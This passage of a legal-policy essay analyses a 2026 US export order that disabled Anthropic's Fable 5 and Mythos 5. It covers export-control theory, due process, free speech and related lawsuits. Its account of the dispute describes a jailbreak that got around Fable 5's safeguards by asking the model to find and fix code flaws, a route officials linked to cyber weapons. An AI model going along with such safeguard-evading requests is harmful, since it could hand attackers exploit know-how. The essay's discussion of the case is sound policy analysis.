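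The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved users, and Fable 5, which Schenck describes as a locked-down version of the same technology (*Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

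The government eased the order in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of "trusted partners" using Mythos 5 and for the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, after 19 days, with new safeguards that passed more requests to weaker models.

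Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Officials never issued an order that OpenAI could challenge in court. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic's shutdown and had good reason to agree. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the program voluntary in name only.

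In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework that the June 2 order called for and declined to publish it. It apparently remained unpublished in early December, and Congress had not enacted a substitute. Developers who had not been shown the framework could not know what requirements a model had to meet or who would decide whether it met them.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government did not publish its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by his account the company refused.

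Anthropic described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that the problem also affected models that had been on the market for months. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

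Both sides could be describing the same demonstration, because finding a flaw in order to fix it is also the first step in exploiting it. Neither side published a test of the more important question, which is how much further an attacker could get with Fable 5 than with its competitors. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, complains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report from an expert evaluation.

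### How one letter can create a license requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the regulations, which are public and normally apply to every exporter.

In an "is informed" letter, the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The June 2026 order was broader than any earlier use of these letters.

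Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 Act that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a section of the regulations that lets the bureau require a license if an item might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing that they might reach such services. But the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians, and the firm knows of no precedent for that.

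Export law also applies inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a French engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in Texas, the employer has exported them to France. The rule does not apply to U.S. permanent residents.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

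When someone in Toronto sends Claude a question, the weights stay on a server and only an answer crosses the border. The government could point to three different things as the export:

| Possible export | Whom a control would cover | How well it fits existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone abroad who receives a copy, and foreign staff who can use the file directly | Well, because the file is the technology itself |
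| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if the answer is needed to develop or use another controlled item |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because the bureau has long treated remote access to software as a service |

Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", and his case is strongest for model weights. The Biden administration had put some weights on the control list in its AI Diffusion Rule, though the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Rozenshtein also thinks the definition of "technology" arguably covers dangerous answers. He is much less sure about access, and says the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch dangerous answers.

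Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against the order. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. A chatbot's user never sees its weights, design or source code. The essay also doubts that the theory about dangerous answers can justify the letter, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make.

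The government would likely reply that a foreign laboratory with access to the model could distill it into one of its own, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to source code, but the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, so the mere possibility of a laborious extraction has not counted as a release before.

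Past practice also weakens the government's case. Mayer Brown points to bureau opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside the rules, and all three were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill is only modest evidence that the bureau lacked this power, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. But under *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and they have little reason to prefer an agency's sudden reversal to its settled view.

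Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay therefore disagree less than "plausible" and "doubtful" suggest. Both say a control on weights would have a fairly strong legal basis. On the blanket ban on access, the essay's argument is stronger, and a court would probably have ruled against the government if it had reached the question.

### Foreign staff and a model used in-house

The order's legal basis is firmest where it applies to foreign employees' access to model weights, which is also the part that matters most for in-house training. Some of Anthropic's foreign employees work with the weights directly, and the Harvard essay concedes that access to weights is probably a release.

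Suppose the company in the running example employs a dozen engineers on work visas, and Commerce has put the weights of very large models on its control list. Training software periodically saves the unfinished weights to files, and the company would need a license before any of those engineers could open them, although it has no customers and sends nothing abroad. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the June letter could require licenses for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. The bureau could also control the know-how for training such models, which would affect the engineers before the run began. But a rule that stopped colleagues from discussing methods would look much more like the restriction on Daniel Bernstein's encryption research.

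If the company gave the work only to citizens and permanent residents, it could finish its 29-day run without exporting anything. The June letter also mentioned "in-country" transfers, but in export law that means passing an item between users inside a foreign country. Export law can therefore control who works on a run but cannot forbid the run itself.

The difference may be small in practice. Rozenshtein notes that frontier companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. A company that could not replace its visa holders would have to wait for the license, and an official could delay the run indefinitely by not acting on the application. He adds that such a control might keep away the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

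### Major questions and free speech

An export order is easier to defend under the major questions doctrine than a domestic training license. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. The 2018 Act also expressly mentions interim controls on emerging technology, while the President had no comparably explicit statutory text for his tariffs. A temporary letter about two models may not even raise a major question.

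It would be different if Commerce routinely used such letters to decide which American models could reach the market. The department would be using a power over exports to run a domestic industry, contrary to its own earlier reading, while Congress was considering separate bills on remote access and frontier models. This would resemble EPA's use of the Clean Air Act in *West Virginia*. The June 2 disclaimer would also make it awkward for the same administration to argue that Congress had plainly intended a licensing system.

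The First Amendment argument is stronger here than it would be against a license to train, because the order led to Americans losing access to a model, Fable 5, that they were using to get information and to write. The government would answer that it had restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose how to comply. But officials must have known, or soon learned, that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones. *TikTok v. Garland* would help the government because of the security interest, although that case concerned a law Congress had written about a single app under a foreign adversary's control. Lutnick's order set no public test for granting a license, and courts are suspicious of permit systems for speech that lack one.

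The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly demanding changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Nobody has shown that this happened in June, but an unpublished framework would make such a demand very hard to detect.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

Another dispute with Anthropic shows how officials can use discretionary power against a critic. The company had supplied Claude to the military on the condition that nobody use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic publicly explained its refusal on February 26.

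The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3, based on a four-page memorandum dated three days after the announcements.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), holding that the government had punished the company for its speech. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, and it could not. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place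 for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. A day after the designation, a senior official emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

Lin also held that Hegseth had exceeded the procurement statute and that his reasons appeared to be a pretext. She did not question the department's right to choose another supplier. She objected that the government had gone beyond its role as a customer and used its regulatory power, which a licensing agency would always be using.

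Anthropic then lost a related case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a different procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk in its continued use of Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company had argued that this designation, too, was unconstitutional. Anthropic said it was considering further review. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticized the decision for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

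The designation that survived concerned the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work on them, an area where courts defer more to the government. Even so, it shows that a security decision can survive a record of open hostility. A retaliation claim against the June export order would have been harder to win than the case before Lin. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But the report of a jailbreak gave Commerce a reason unrelated to Anthropic's statements, and the department lifted the restrictions within weeks.

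### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's reasons for acting without that procedure.

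Lin's ruling gives an example of a government mistake that a hearing could have prevented. The Pentagon warned in its memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But the company cannot access or alter a model once the military has deployed it, and the government later stopped relying on that claim. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in a day if officials had shown it the memorandum first.

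She relied partly on *Hesai*, an August 2026 decision about a company that the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit held that the government must ordinarily tell the company what it proposes, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply. The government can delay these steps when the matter is urgent, as when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned.

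Commerce had a stronger case for acting quickly in June than the Pentagon had in March, because hackers could already have been using the jailbreak. By Sacks's account, officials also gave Anthropic some warning by asking it to fix or withdraw the model. But if they had time to ask, they probably had time to put the evidence in writing. A real emergency would excuse acting before a hearing, but the company should still get one soon afterward, and private negotiations with the White House are a poor substitute.

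The government could also argue that Anthropic lost nothing the Constitution protects. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument works for customers abroad, but it is much weaker for foreign employees in California, or for American customers who lost access to the models as a foreseeable result of the order.

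### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue over the export order and said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction.

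MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claims that the government exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency economic powers law, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies. The last claim faces a serious obstacle because the export statute exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary review under that Act. Legion would probably have to show that Commerce clearly exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Legion also made a free speech argument by calling Fable and its answers "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the emergency law.

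Fable 5 returned eight days after Legion sued, and there was no sign by early December that the court had ruled. The case may well be moot, since Legion has its access back, although a government cannot always end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct. The court may ask whether the government is free to resume it, and Commerce never withdrew its legal theory, which would help Legion on that point. A judge might still prefer to wait for a new order, so it remains unsettled whether a company exports a model when the model answers a foreigner's question.

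### The case for acting quickly

Defenders of the order can fairly argue that someone had to be able to act that week. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed, attackers could have used it within hours, while Congress has spent more than a year on frontier AI bills without passing one. Switching off a hosted model is also reversible, unlike releasing its weights. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticizes the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

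Londoño opposes formal licensing but thinks improvised licensing may be worse. A licensing agency such as the Food and Drug Administration has to give reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can appeal its decisions. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the alleged danger from the press.

Congress could fix that without giving up speed. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional stop order lasting up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines partly by the scale of deaths, injuries or property damage. A working cyber weapon might qualify, but a jailbreak that revealed a few known software flaws would not. Had this been law in June, the government would have had to decide which of the two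 it faced and defend that decision in court.
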